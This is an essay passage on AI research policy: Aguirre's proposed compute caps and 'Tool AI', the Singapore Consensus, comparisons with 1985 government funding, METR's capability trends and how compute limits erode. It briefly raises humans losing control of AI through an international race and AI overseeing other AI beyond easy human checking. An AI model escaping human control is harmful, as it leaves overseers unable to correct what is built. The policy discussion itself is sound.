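In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls for a sharper change of direction. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants governments to prevent such systems until someone can guarantee that they are safe. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which has one or two of these properties. AlphaGo, for example, is extremely capable but plays only Go, while a small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous.

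Aguirre proposes legal limits and government funding rather than relying on persuading researchers. Keep The Future Human, the essay's website, lists legal limits on computing power, tracking of its use and strict liability for developers among the main measures. Aguirre expects that companies unable to build bigger models would put their money into making smaller ones better and more specialised. He also wants an "Apollo project" for controllable AI, in which the US government would pay for security features in chips, mathematical proofs that a system has properties such as an off-switch, and AI tools for science.

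*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer under Aguirre's plan and that even Tool AI could displace many workers. Its answer to whether people could manage such tools is "a clear...maybe", at least if they stayed about as powerful as the leading systems of the time. Aguirre last revised the essay in March 2025, and public models have since become far more capable. Governments that adopted his plan now would have to withdraw existing systems or accept more powerful tools than he had in mind.

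*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) shows what people can agree on without such limits. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, helped prepare it. It recommends more work on testing AI systems, building them safely, controlling them after release and preparing society for failures. Many of its priorities, such as AI tools that help defenders repair software faster and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, closely fit differential technology development.

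The contributors chose subjects on which rivals can share results with little disadvantage to themselves. This choice makes agreement easier but leaves out the question of whether to build general AI at all. The statement comes with no research budget and is meant to guide other funders. It also warns that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Funding new safety methods will not help much where companies do not use the ones they already have.

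### A warning from word prediction

Choosing narrow tasks may not keep AI narrow, as the history of language models shows. IBM's speech group predicted words to help a computer take dictation, a project that a funder in 1985 who supported only narrow applications would have approved. The same task later produced systems that write programs and prove theorems.

A defender of narrow AI can reply that design, data and scale made these systems general, not the task. IBM's models stayed narrow while they used limited text and small computers. They led to general systems only after researchers changed the design and trained much larger models on text about almost everything. AlphaZero's chess network stayed narrow because its data contained only chess. A government could therefore allow word prediction but limit the breadth of the data or the amount of compute.

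This reply is sound, but it means that a policy has to control training data, since a promise to work on dictation or translation means little if the developer trains on the whole web. Limits on data can work in particular areas. Casper and Mindermann report that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard that users find hardest to remove from a downloadable model. Restricting the breadth of data in general would be much harder, because text is easy to copy and companies already hold enormous collections.

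Being narrow would not exempt Scientist AI from the warning, since it learns from the same broad data as other models. LawZero is relying on the system having no hidden goals. Aguirre's plan addresses the warning more directly, because its limit on compute applies whatever a developer says the model is for.

### 1985 and 2026

Governments have a harder time steering AI research with grants than they did in 1985, because companies now invest so much more. US federal agencies spent $157 million on AI research that year, enough to influence what many university laboratories did. Casper and Mindermann expect AI investment in 2026 to exceed the annual output of one of the world's thirty largest economies, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Canada and Germany's grant to LawZero is less than a thousandth of that. Governments can still fund neglected research, but they can't outspend companies on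 the directions those companies want to pursue.

In 1989 LeCun's group could train a useful network on one workstation, so no government could have monitored everyone who might do the same. The largest models now need data centres that only a few companies and states can afford, which gives regulators fewer places to watch but leaves dissenters dependent on others for machines. In July 2026 LawZero accepted a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, whose chips also train the models that LawZero hopes to replace. Public computing centres could let outside researchers test AI methods, as MOSIS let researchers test chip designs, though at a far higher price.

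Competition between states helps to justify AI research now, as Japan's plans helped to justify Strategic Computing in 1985, but the stakes are higher. Aguirre argues that a race between the United States and China would end with both losing control of what they build. Each government may agree but still fear that stopping alone would only hand the other the lead. Rivalry can also bring money for alternatives. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents cooperation on AI as a way to depend less on foreign technology, and names LawZero's research as a possible area for joint work.

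The biggest difference from 1985 is that AI now does some of the research. METR (November 2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI completes in half its attempts was doubling about every 3.6 months. In the same report, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. A three-year grant, like the one DARPA gave IBM's translation group, would cover ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in task length if the trend held. A funder who waits for the final report before changing priorities could be far too late.

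AI systems that do research could help with steering by making research labour cheap. A funder could then test ten unpopular ideas for what one used to cost, and safety research would no longer have to wait for enough people to train in it. But the companies with the most compute can run the most of these systems, so the directions they choose would probably gain more. Cheaper research also makes a direction harder to abandon, because it further shrinks the "tiny effort" in Bostrom's conjecture. Casper and Mindermann add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which makes it harder for people to check whether the work is going where they intended.

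### Research agendas and limits on compute

A limit on compute makes some research directions unavailable, whereas a research agenda only makes one more attractive. A limit also has the advantage that nobody has to predict which method will succeed, since it would have covered logic programming and neural networks equally. It would also bind companies that don't want government grants, which an agenda cannot do.

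In the 1980s and 1990s, slow computers limited neural networks to small tasks such as reading digits. A deliberate limit on computing power might have the same effect, but only while governments could enforce it.

Better methods would weaken a fixed limit on compute over time. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold a year. Two years after a government set a limit, developers could therefore achieve results within it that had previously taken 100 times as much compute. Ho's range puts that figure between 4 and 2,500 times. The government would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. Progress would probably slow under a strict limit, though, because some of the most valuable methods help mainly in large models.

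Sanderson and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, as a sign of what developers can do with restricted hardware. Its final training took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for a Meta model that was trained on better chips and did about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and the two models differed in other ways. The company's chief executive said that money had never been its problem, only the bans on advanced chips, so American export controls evidently made its work harder, though they didn't prevent it from building a model close to the best.

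A limit on compute in one country would also mostly move the work to rival funders abroad, just as American laboratories carried on after Britain cut AI funding in the 1970s. An international limit would need the agreement of the few states that can build the largest data centres, and probably of the companies that make the chips. That is far fewer parties than a worldwide agreement on research topics would need, but each would have much more to give up.
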